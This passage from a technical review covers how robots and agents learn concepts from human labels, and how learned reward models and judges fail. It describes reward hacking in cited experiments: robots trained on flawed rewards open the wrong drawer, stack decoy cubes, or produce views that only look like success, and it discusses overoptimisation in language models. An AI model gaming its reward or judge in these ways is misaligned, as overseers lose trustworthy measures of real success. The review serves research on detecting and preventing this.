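The causal link could be very useful to the building manager. Suppose her cleaning robot has a moisture sensor on its wheels. If the wheels go from dry to wet, the floor under them was almost certainly wet just before, whether or not there was a sign. Searching for such moments would find unsigned puddles that her 60 photographs missed, because the search selects states by a physical effect rather than by appearance. But the robot must drive through puddles to learn about them. The method also doesn't target signs on dry floor, since they don't wet the wheels.

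PRESCA keeps each new classifier in its vocabulary so that later users don't have to teach the word again. Those users benefit from the 303 answers already given, but they also inherit any mistakes. If a second user asks the agent to avoid the "storage area", the agent applies the first user's boundary, and PRESCA doesn't ask the second user any questions because it already has the word.

When PRESCA uses a learned classifier to teach a further concept, it asks the user to confirm each example it finds with the classifier. This can catch false alarms but not misses, because PRESCA never asks about states that the classifier fails to mark.

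### Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) use a simulator to reduce the number of labels they need. Their robot arm sees objects as point clouds, the sets of points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces. Learning a word directly from point clouds can take thousands of labelled examples. But the simulator also holds the exact position, orientation and size of every object, and a network can learn much faster from those few numbers.

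The method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), has two stages. In the first, a person labels several hundred simulated scenes, and a small network learns the word from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes. In the second, the small network labels 80,000 random simulated scenes, and a larger network learns the word from their point clouds. Only the larger network runs on the real robot, where exact positions aren't available.

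The researchers tested nine spatial concepts, including "near", "upright", "front" and two versions of "above". Each describes a movable object, usually in relation to a fixed one. A formula defines each concept, and a simulated person uses it to answer the questions. For example, the value of "near" falls to zero when the objects are 30 centimetres apart.

The two versions of "above" are a small example of this report's problem, because a user would call both of them "above" but they disagree in some states. Bobu and colleagues treat them as separate concepts. The first requires the direction from the fixed object to the other to be within 45 degrees of vertical. The second requires the objects to overlap when seen from overhead. Both give "yes" for a mug held directly over a can. If the mug is 30 centimetres higher than the can and 20 centimetres to one side, the angle is about 34 degrees,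 so the first version gives "yes", but the objects don't overlap, so the second gives "no". For a cup standing near the edge of a wide tray, the first gives "no" and the second gives "yes".

PCB can ask for help in several ways. The person can arrange the objects to show an example, which takes an expert about 10 minutes per 100 examples. Or PCB can arrange them and ask for a yes or no, which takes about 2 minutes per 100. It has three ways of choosing a scene for the second kind of question:

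- *Random* places the objects anywhere.
- *Confusion* searches for a scene that the current classifier scores at 0.5, halfway between no and yes.
- *Augment* takes an earlier example with the rarer answer, usually a positive, and changes it slightly.

Random questions are inefficient for most of these words because random scenes contain few positives, on average only 8 for every 100 negatives when "near" and "forward" are excluded. The augment strategy therefore helped most when there were few labels. A mixture of the random and confusion strategies was the most consistent, though no single strategy was best for every word.

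With 500 yes/no answers, PCB's larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most of the nine words. Half the test scenes were positive, so guessing would score 50%. A network that learned from the same kind of answers without the simple classifier eventually reached about 70% on "near" and the two versions of "above". It did no better than chance on the other six words, which require recognising things like the front of a teapot. When the simulated person chose the examples, PCB reached 80% with about 200. By the expert's timings, choosing that many examples would take 20 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for giving 500 yes/no answers.

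### Errors that the simple classifier passes on

The larger network is trained on the 80,000 automatic labels, not on the person's answers, so if the simple classifier is wrong about some kind of scene, the larger network is given the same wrong label each time. A mistake covering 2% of scenes produces 1,600 labels that are wrong in the same way. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed in experiments that training builds patterned errors like these into the concept. Another million scenes labeled by the same classifier would reinforce the mistake.

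The share of wrong labels could be large. Suppose a simple classifier is 80% accurate on both positives and negatives, and its word has the average ratio of 8 positives to 100 negatives. About 5,900 of the 80,000 random scenes are then positive, and the classifier labels about 4,700 of them "yes". It also labels about 14,800 negatives "yes", so three-quarters of its "yes" labels are wrong. Its errors may not be spread so evenly, and more questions would reduce them. Accuracy on a test set that is half positive does not reveal how many "yes" labels would be wrong in use, because the test set has far fewer negatives per positive than the robot will meet.

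Bobu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers by reversing a random share of them. The simple classifier tolerated error rates of 1% to 10% but performed much worse at 25%. They note that random mistakes may be a poor model of human error. A person with a slightly different idea of "above", for example, will be wrong about the same scenes every time. Bobu and colleagues also say they have yet to study concepts taught by real people.

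With PCB, the user also answers three questions about the word itself, including whether the objects' sizes matter. The answers speed up learning for all nine words because PCB can drop information that is irrelevant to the word. But a wrong answer could cause lasting errors. A user who is thinking of the mug over the can may say that size doesn't matter for "above". PCB then removes sizes from the simple classifier's input, so the classifier can't check for overlap. If the user later says "yes" to the cup on the wide tray and "no" to a cup in the same position beside a small saucer, the classifier gets the same input for both scenes and can't match both answers.

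The robot uses the learned word to place objects, not to classify scenes. It searches for the position that scores highest for, say, "near the can", and puts the object there. The researchers tested this by searching for better positions in 1,000 scenes where the word was false. For most words, over half of the chosen positions satisfied the true definition. The networks that learned directly from the answers did far worse, and some barely passed 10%. Still, the result looks less impressive than 80% accuracy on test scenes. One likely reason is that searching for the highest score also finds positions where the score is wrongly high, much as policies can exploit a reward model.

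A real robot arm found good positions for new objects, but it sometimes knocked them into the fixed object because the method ignores collisions. A word taught with PCB could also become one of the features that Merker and colleagues take as given, and that feature would then have the same errors.

### Asking about claimed successes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that asking the user to label the states on which a classifier was least certain worked poorly for teaching a robot to recognise when it had succeeded at a task. Asking about such states is the usual advice in *active learning*, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box or put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task the user supplied 80 pictures of success,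 and the classifier learned to score new camera images by how likely they were to show success. The robot received this score as its reward.

The robot tries to reach images with high scores, so a false alarm is far more harmful than a miss. If an image of the mug beside the coaster gets a high score, the robot learns to put the mug there. Questions about uncertain images can improve the classifier's accuracy without removing that false alarm. Singh and colleagues therefore had the robot ask, at regular intervals, about the highest-scoring image it had seen since the last question. If a false alarm attracts the robot, the robot will eventually ask about it.

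They combined this with an older method that needs no questions. The older method trains the classifier to treat the user's pictures as successes and everything the robot has done so far as failures. The table shows success rates on the real robot over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Classifier alone | With questions | With the robot's own states as failures | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
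| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The questions work differently in the combined method because all the robot's states already count as failures. A "no" from the user therefore changes nothing, while a "yes" adds the image to the examples of success. These additions matter more as the robot improves, because its real successes would otherwise appear only among the failures. With 75 questions for about 19,000 steps, most of its successes still appear only there.

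Asking about the states that the classifier scores highest works when the word describes a goal, but it would fail when the word describes something to avoid. The agent then moves towards states that the classifier leaves unmarked, where the dangerous errors are misses. Under the sign rule, the building manager's robot would ask about frames with a clear yellow sign, because those score highest for "wet floor". It might learn that a sign on dry floor is a false alarm, but it would never ask about a puddle without a sign.

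Reversing the rule, so that the robot asks about the frames that look most certainly dry, doesn't help much. A sign detector gives an unsigned puddle the same low score as ordinary dry floor, so the robot would choose almost at random and need about 200 questions on average to find an unsigned puddle. Asking about the frames the classifier is uncertain about would be no better, because the puddle isn't among them. The table applies each strategy to a robot that has learned the sign rule.

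| States it asks about | Used by | What the manager would be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | Soni and colleagues, Bobu and colleagues | Mostly ordinary floor, with an unsigned puddle about once in 200 frames |
| States just before a known effect | Soni and colleagues | The floor as the wheels got wet, with or without a sign |
| States close to a known positive | Soni and colleagues, Bobu and colleagues | More views of puddles like those she has already labelled |
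| States with a score near the middle | Bobu and colleagues | Half-hidden signs and other yellow objects |
| States with the highest score | Singh and colleagues | Clear signs, including any left on dry floor |

The last three strategies depend on what the robot has already learned or been shown, so they efficiently refine a roughly correct concept but are much less useful when the classifier has learned the wrong one. Of the strategies in the table, only the known effect lets the robot look for wet floor without relying on signs or luck.

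### Labelling a whole journey with a few questions

Some words have a logical structure that greatly reduces the number of labels an agent needs. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues teach simulated agents to recognise "irreversible" states, from which they can't recover without help, such as when a robot has knocked its only mug off the table. Once one state on a journey is irreversible, every later state is too, so the agent can find the turning point by binary search. It asks for a label on the middle state of the journey, then on the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A journey of 500 steps needs about nine labels.

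One experiment used a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not climb out of. About 3,260 answers were enough to label all 200,000 states the agent visited, while two earlier methods needed a label for every state.

Even so, the finished classifier was badly wrong about most of the maze. It correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues note that this error helped, because it kept the agent from wandering. But if someone moved the goal, the agent would avoid safe corridors and call for help when it entered one, and no one could have foreseen this from its record on the old task.

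Binary search also makes each answer more important. Suppose the agent falls into a trench at step 400, but the user wrongly says that it was already stuck at step 250. The search never checks the later steps, so that one answer mislabels 150 states. The method also needs a word that keeps applying once it starts to apply, and few words do. A robot can leave a wet floor and come back to it, so an answer about one moment doesn't determine the labels for the rest of the journey.

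### Asking about imagined states

In all these methods except PCB, the user labels only states that the agent has visited. That is a serious limitation when the aim is to keep the agent from visiting a state. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way around it called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The system first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to generate imagined behaviour, asks the user to label it, and trains a reward model on the labels before the agent acts in the real environment.

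ReQueST searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour: behaviour that the reward model scores high, behaviour that it scores low, behaviour that it is uncertain about, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. High-scoring behaviour can expose the false alarms that Singh and colleagues worried about, and can do so before a robot acts on them. Low-scoring behaviour can show that the reward model wrongly classifies something harmless as dangerous.

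In one test, ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states even though the agent never entered a trap during training. The comparison methods recognised none. Questions about uncertain behaviour helped in two of the test domains, which seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' findings, but the two projects had different aims. ReQueST was meant to produce a reward model that would still work when the agent started from unfamiliar states, while Singh and colleagues wanted to stop one robot from exploiting one classifier. When the test states resembled the training states, ReQueST's chosen questions either failed to improve the results or made them worse.

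The system must also balance how useful its generated states are against how realistic they are. It will mostly generate familiar states if it stays close to those its world model assigns high probability, but if it strays too far, it will ask about things that can't happen. A world model trained in the manager's building might never generate an unsigned puddle, because every puddle in its training data stood next to a sign.

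The first version used simulated users and two-dimensional worlds. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with paid contractors and a three-dimensional arena, where the agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. To provide data for the world model, twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could. Teaching the word took only 10 hours. One contractor watched short videos generated by the world model and drew a curve for each, rating how well the agent was doing at every moment, with the lowest value whenever it came too close to the edge. Of these videos, 500 showed random behaviour and 200 were made to have especially high or low predicted rewards.

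The finished agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary agent that learned by trial and error collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Training with the new method involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by the contractors while exploring. Repeating the process without those falls in the data made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety, apparently because it had learned enough from states near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning states, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and the only unsafe act is to let go.

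Simple labels worked much worse than curves. When the contractors marked moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of "good" to learn from. More curves of the same kind would not have helped much either, since performance levelled off after about 250.

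The contractors' instructions fixed the labels for many of the hard cases in advance. If the agent got too close to the edge, they had to give the lowest value, even if it was only slightly too close. If a video was too blurred to understand, they had to give zero, the same value as for an empty view. A learned world model is likely to render unfamiliar situations least clearly, so the states where human judgement would be most valuable may be the ones that get this neutral label.

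The researchers also had trouble telling a good reward model from a bad one before using it. They held back some of the contractors' curves as a test set, but a reward model's error on that set did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. This was partly because the drawn values varied from video to video, and partly because the labelled videos did not necessarily cover the states the agent later visited. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena and counting apples, which they admit would not be possible for a robot whose mistakes could hurt someone.

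## Experiments in which the agent's behaviour decides which states occur

The agents that Rahtz and colleagues trained visited states that the labelled videos did not cover. Training makes this kind of mismatch likely because the labels describe states that occurred beforehand. Training then changes the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that the agent reaches high-scoring states more often. If the scores come from a *reward model*, a learned model whose output serves as the reward, some of the highest scores may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the trained policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

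Suppose the manager's robot now earns a reward for mopping wet floor, and a camera identifies wet floor using the sign rule. The robot will learn to look for yellow signs. Signs left on dry floor may be rare in the building, but the robot will visit them often because it earns a reward for mopping beside them.

### How training changes the frequency of outcomes

Engineers usually limit how far training can move a policy, so that it doesn't lose the useful behaviour it started with. A common objective is to maximise

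average score − *β* × KL(new policy, old policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* is the price of moving them. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

new probability of an outcome = old probability × e^(score/*β*) ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A small *β* means strong optimisation.

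Suppose the untrained robot mops wet floor on 17% of its trips, mops dry floor beside a forgotten sign on 14%, and achieves nothing on the other 69%. The sign rule gives these outcomes average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, the multipliers e^(score/*β*) are 4.95, 4.06 and 1.49, and the new shares are about 35%, 23% and 42%. The robot now mops wet floor about twice as often, but it also mops dry floor beside a forgotten sign about two-thirds more often.

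The table continues the case with stronger optimisation, and adds a version in which the mistake scores 0.9, above real success.

| *β* | Success, mistake scores 0.7 | Mistake, scores 0.7 | Success, mistake scores 0.9 | Mistake, scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 29% | 39% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
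| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its score is above the average, which is 0.37 in the first version. The mistake can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the aimless trips that make up most of the robot's day. If the mistake scores higher than success, strong optimisation eventually replaces success with the mistake.

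A rare outcome's share of trips can grow much faster. Suppose an outcome occurs once in a thousand trips before training and scores 0.9, while everything else scores 0.2. After training with *β* = 0.1, it occurs in 52% of trips. Its density ratio, as used in the earlier bound, is therefore more than 500, and training always produces the largest ratios where the scores are highest.

### Small errors before training and large losses after it

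Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in value between the best possible policy and the trained one. Training error is averaged over the states in the training data, while regret depends on which states the trained policy visits.

A bound from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, shows what else a guarantee would need. For policies of the reweighted form above, and with regret measured after subtracting the KL penalty,

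regret ≤ (1/2*β*) × coverage factor × error variance.

The error variance measures how much the gap between score and true value varies over the distribution that supplied the labels. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy to its probability in that distribution, where the policy can be the trained one, the ideal one or any of a range between them. The error variance can be very small even when the coverage factor is very large.

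Their worked example has one good output, worth 0, which the judge scores correctly, and a set of bad outputs, each worth −1, which the judge scores above 0. If the bad outputs have a combined probability of 0.1% before training and the judge scores each one 0.5, its mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.002. Training at *β* = 0.05 then raises the combined probability of the bad outputs to 96%.

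Labelling more outputs from the untrained model helps little. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs and each label corrects only its own output's score. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even with 71,000 such labels, there is a 95% probability that the trained model would produce bad outputs at least 72% of the time. About 1,540 labels are enough if the outputs are drawn from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives extra weight to outputs that training might favour. Both methods would need fewer labels if correcting the score of one bad output also corrected the scores of similar ones.

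A policy with high regret falls well short of the best policy but can still be better than no agent at all, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They note that some theoretical work, including that of Fluri and colleagues, also compares performance with the worst case, which is what a knowledgeable and malicious agent would achieve. They propose using the value when nobody deploys the agent as the baseline instead. By that standard, a robot that mops wet floor on 35% of its trips and dry floor on 23% may be worth having.

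The best-known experiments on this problem used language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against a second. Too much optimisation against the second model lowered the score from the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on lists of grading criteria. On a medical test, the independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score from the training criteria rose to 72%. Engineers who have an independent score can stop training when it starts to fall.

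### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the independent measure of success kept rising. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

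The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight video frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. The simulator recorded what the drawers did, but Robometer did not receive that record. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting policy with the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. They also tested several of the finished policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each reward.

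| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | – | – |
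| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Success and wrong-drawer failures rose together in all five Robometer runs. Training on the true reward raised success at least as much but left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, so Robometer's scores caused the increase in these failures, not the task or the training method. On the real robot, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward (95% interval about 4 to 25). The interval is wide, but each of the three Robometer policies tested there opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the true reward.

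A second starting policy shows where the new failures came from. Luo and colleagues ran it from the same 512 starting points before and after each of five training runs. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training mostly turned aimless attempts into drawer-opening, with little selection for the correct drawer.

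### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would normally check that a reward model can separate successes from failures, and Robometer does this well. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and these were easy to reject. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures alone, a success came out ahead only 54% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

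0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%.

A reward model could look accurate even if it ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. Robometer ranked them that way with the second starting policy.

To find out what Robometer had learned, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. "Pick up the cup" brought every score close to zero, so Robometer uses the instruction to identify the task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, videos in which the robot had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. The user's concept is "middle drawer open", while the learned concept is close to "a drawer open". They agree on successes and most failures, and differ only when the robot opens another drawer.

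The engineer's other check is whether success rises during training, and the reweighting formula explains why it did. The starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both far above the average of 0.32 for all its attempts. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts to match the gain in score from training, the formula predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The researchers treat the formula as a first approximation because it can only shift probability among things the policy already does, while real training can also create new behaviour. For one of their control rewards, it predicted a 28-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 16.

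In a more restricted set-up, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise for the policy. With one of two training algorithms, the robot concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest, and its success rate fell. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64 and successes fell from 10 to 4.

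### Predictions made before training

An explanation that arrives after the result is cheap, so Luo and colleagues used a second task to make predictions in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube standing nearby. Its starting policy mostly chose a cube by position, and Robometer's scores also depended more on position than on which cube the robot stacked. With a decoy of nearly the same red, the average scores were:

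| | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target cube on the block | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Decoy cube on the block | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy stood in the second position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts with the decoy there, and fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. A third arrangement put the target back in the first position but mixed in episodes with a blue decoy, which Robometer scored very low. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, the blue episodes outweighed the near-red ones, and wrong stacks again fell to zero, as predicted.

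The researchers derived from this a check that an engineer can run before any training. The engineer runs the starting policy once, labels each attempt by its outcome, and scores every attempt with the reward model. The engineer then compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

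Applying the phrase "attempts they could replace" requires judgement, however. In the drawer task it meant all attempts. In the stacking task it meant only correct stacks, because a policy that chooses by position trades one cube for the other. If the stacking check had used all attempts, it would have flagged the swapped arrangement too, even though training removed the wrong stacks there completely. Those stacks scored 0.52, while the average attempt scored only 0.34. The engineer therefore has to understand how the policy makes its choices and know which failure to look for, since someone has to label it.

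### Re-rendering the scene

Luo and colleagues then removed the score that the robot earned by moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator to each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed it beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

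Training on the new scores gave almost the same results as training on the true drawer opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the rate of wrong stacks dropped from 20% to zero and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

Simpler repairs failed. One gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, but the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Another repair subtracted the score that the same video received under an instruction naming the wrong drawer, but this ranked the wrong-drawer failures above the successes. Optimising more gently only slowed the growth of the failures.

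The method needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore a scene. It works only when the robot gets its score by moving something. A forgotten sign on dry floor stands in the same place before and after the robot arrives, so putting it back would change nothing.

### How much a more accurate reward model helps

Testing a reward model on held-out examples can help predict how well policies trained on it will perform, though the drawer results might suggest otherwise. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each one's accuracy on held-out attempts at three simulated tasks, and trained robot policies on each. Accuracy and policy performance correlated at 0.83.

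They also built the RoboReward-8B model that appears in the drawer table. Most robot videos show successes, so they created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. A smaller version of the model trained with these artificial failures was wrong by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.45 points when trained without them.

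On a real robot, training with rewards from RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Training with rewards from a person gave 75% and 90%, and with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Yet the same model increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared reward models of very different quality, counted only successes, and used the instruction "Pull the drawer out", which doesn't specify which drawer. Accuracy of that kind predicts how well a robot will learn to open drawers, but it is a poor guide to how a model handles a rare distinction that hardly affects the average. Changing the instructions in the training data was meant to make the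 model's scores depend on them, but RoboReward-8B still scored videos of the middle drawer slightly above videos of the top drawer when the instruction named the top one.

### Policies that only look successful

Both starting policies in the drawer task already opened the right drawer about a fifth of the time. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which robots started with random actions and learned 40 tasks from a model's rewards alone. They plotted the reward model's progress score for each finished policy against the policy's actual performance.

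With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as reward models, many failed policies received high scores despite true success near zero. The models treated a gripper close to an object as a grasp, or an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted, and the policies learned to produce such views. Still, GPT-5's rewards led to at least 50% success on 7 tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so on 5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

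The reweighting formula suggests why starting from a random policy is dangerous. Suppose random actions complete a task once in 10,000 attempts but produce a misleading view once in 100. If both score 0.9, training multiplies their frequencies by the same factor, and the misleading view stays 100 times as common. If the starting policy already succeeds often, real completions begin much more common relative to misleading views.

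The researchers' own reward model, SOLE-R1, describes in words what has changed in the video before it gives a score. With its rewards, the robot reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. When SOLE-R1 failed, it usually reported too little progress rather than too much, which left the robot with nothing to learn from. In a review of 100 attempts, the researchers attributed 42% of GPT-5's failures to detecting a success that hadn't occurred, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as a latch opening, which is a less harmful mistake when the robot seeks high scores.

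The failed attempts in SOLE-R1's training data also mattered here. A version trained only on expert videos, some of them partly reversed, was much easier to exploit and tended to report progress whenever the gripper was merely near its goal.

### Failures that move without any exploitation

In all these experiments, mistakes became more common because the reward model rewarded them. A monitor can also miss a larger share of cases after training that it had no influence on. For example, the cleaning robot might learn from moisture sensors on its wheels to avoid water, while a separate alarm uses the sign rule to report any puddle the robot crosses. Before training, the robot crosses 100 signed puddles and 10 unsigned ones a month, so the alarm misses 9% of the crossings. After training, the robot crosses 5 of each, so the alarm misses half of the crossings, although the number it misses has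 fallen from 10 to 5.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *coverage shift* and produces it in a simulator. A robot arm had to put a 4 cm cube in a tray with a rim 2 cm above its floor. One way to fail was to *hover*, holding the cube over the tray floor without letting go. A vision-language model (Qwen3.8-27B) judged success from the final image, taken by a low camera in front of the tray. The camera showed the gap beneath a cube held above the rim, but the rim could hide the gap if the cube was lower, making it look as if it were resting in the tray. In a separate test on 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim as successes and none of the 160 above it.

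The robot followed a fixed script with a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which it released the cube. In each round it made 100 attempts with randomly drawn settings. The researchers kept the attempts that had succeeded according to the simulator and fitted the next round's settings to those. They recorded the judge's answers but never used them. One control group fitted its settings to every attempt, and another didn't learn.

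| | No learning | Fitted to every attempt | Fitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, share of attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the rim, share of hovers | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers the judge accepted, share of hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

The last row, the share of attempts that ended in an undetected hover, is the product of two others. It fell by more than four-fifths because hovers became about nine times rarer, while the judge's chance of accepting one rose by only about 60%. Someone who looked only at this share would conclude that monitoring had improved, whereas the judge's chance of catching a hover, taken alone, would suggest that the robot had become more dangerous.

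Part of the shift comes from how the researchers fitted the settings. Fitting to every attempt, which teaches the robot nothing about success, accounts for 10.3 points of the 18.9-point rise in acceptance. The script also used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so as the robot learned to release lower, it also hovered lower on the few attempts where it failed to let go. A neural network might not link the two heights. The main result covers one judge, one task and one camera, with only 175 hovers left after training. The researchers also designed this version of the experiment after seeing earlier results. The experiment shows that coverage shift can happen, but does not measure how often it does.

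Before training, the judge accepted none of the failures in the original test images, where every hover seen from this camera was above the rim. When the robot later learned from the judge's answers, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the judge accepted. The test had missed this problem because its images did not include hovers at the height where the judge made the mistake.

Engineers can tell exploitation from a mere shift in which states occur by training a second policy on the true outcome. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures grew only under the learned rewards, so a better reward model would have changed what the robot did. In the tray task, the hovers moved below the rim even under the true reward, so a better judge would only have caught more of the robot's failures.

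Guan and colleagues also let judges choose the attempts to learn from, and tested whether it matters where a judge's errors fall. In a comparison group, they shuffled the judge's answers among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the number of errors in each round's data the same but no longer concentrated them in particular kinds of state. In the worst of eight settings, a smaller judge often accepted cubes that the robot had left on the table behind the tray. When the robot learned from this judge's real answers, it succeeded in 75.8% of attempts and left a cube behind the tray in 15.4%. When it learned from the shuffled answers, it succeeded in 92.8% and left a cube there in 1.2%. Four of the eight settings showed a clear effect, and the others showed little or none. Where the effect appears, it supports the distinction drawn at the start between random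 label error and disagreement, because only errors concentrated in one region gave the robot something consistent to learn.

In an earlier run, adding a second camera view, which the judge checked after accepting the first, raised success in that worst setting from 75.6% to 94.0%. Making the judge stricter was a less reliable way to improve success. In one stacking task, a threshold of 0.995 rejected about two-thirds of the real successes in the test images, and the robot's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

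## Studies of what people mean in unusual cases

In the drawer and tray experiments, the simulator recorded whether the robot had succeeded, so there was always a right answer to check the reward model or the judge against. When a person teaches the word, there may be no right answer. The idea of a user's concept applies only if the user would reach an answer by looking carefully.

### Whether a word has an answer for every case

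In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what people should call an animal that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the past use of "cat" doesn't settle which. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* and described it as "a very fundamental characteristic of most, though not of all, empirical concepts" (quoted in Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*). Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that words have this feature because nobody can foresee every situation in which a word might come up, so no set of rules can fix its use in all of them.

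If Waismann was right, a classifier that calls the giant animal a cat is not making a mistake, because the user does not yet have an answer for that case. The opposing view is that what people mean covers more cases than the definitions they can give, so careful reflection will usually reveal an answer they were already committed to. The building manager who counts spilled oil as wet floor once she thinks about it would be an example. *Epistemicism*, a related position that Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, holds that even a vague word like "thin" has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can discover where it lies. A classifier could then be wrong about a borderline case without anyone being able to show it, which for an engineer is much the same as there being no answer.

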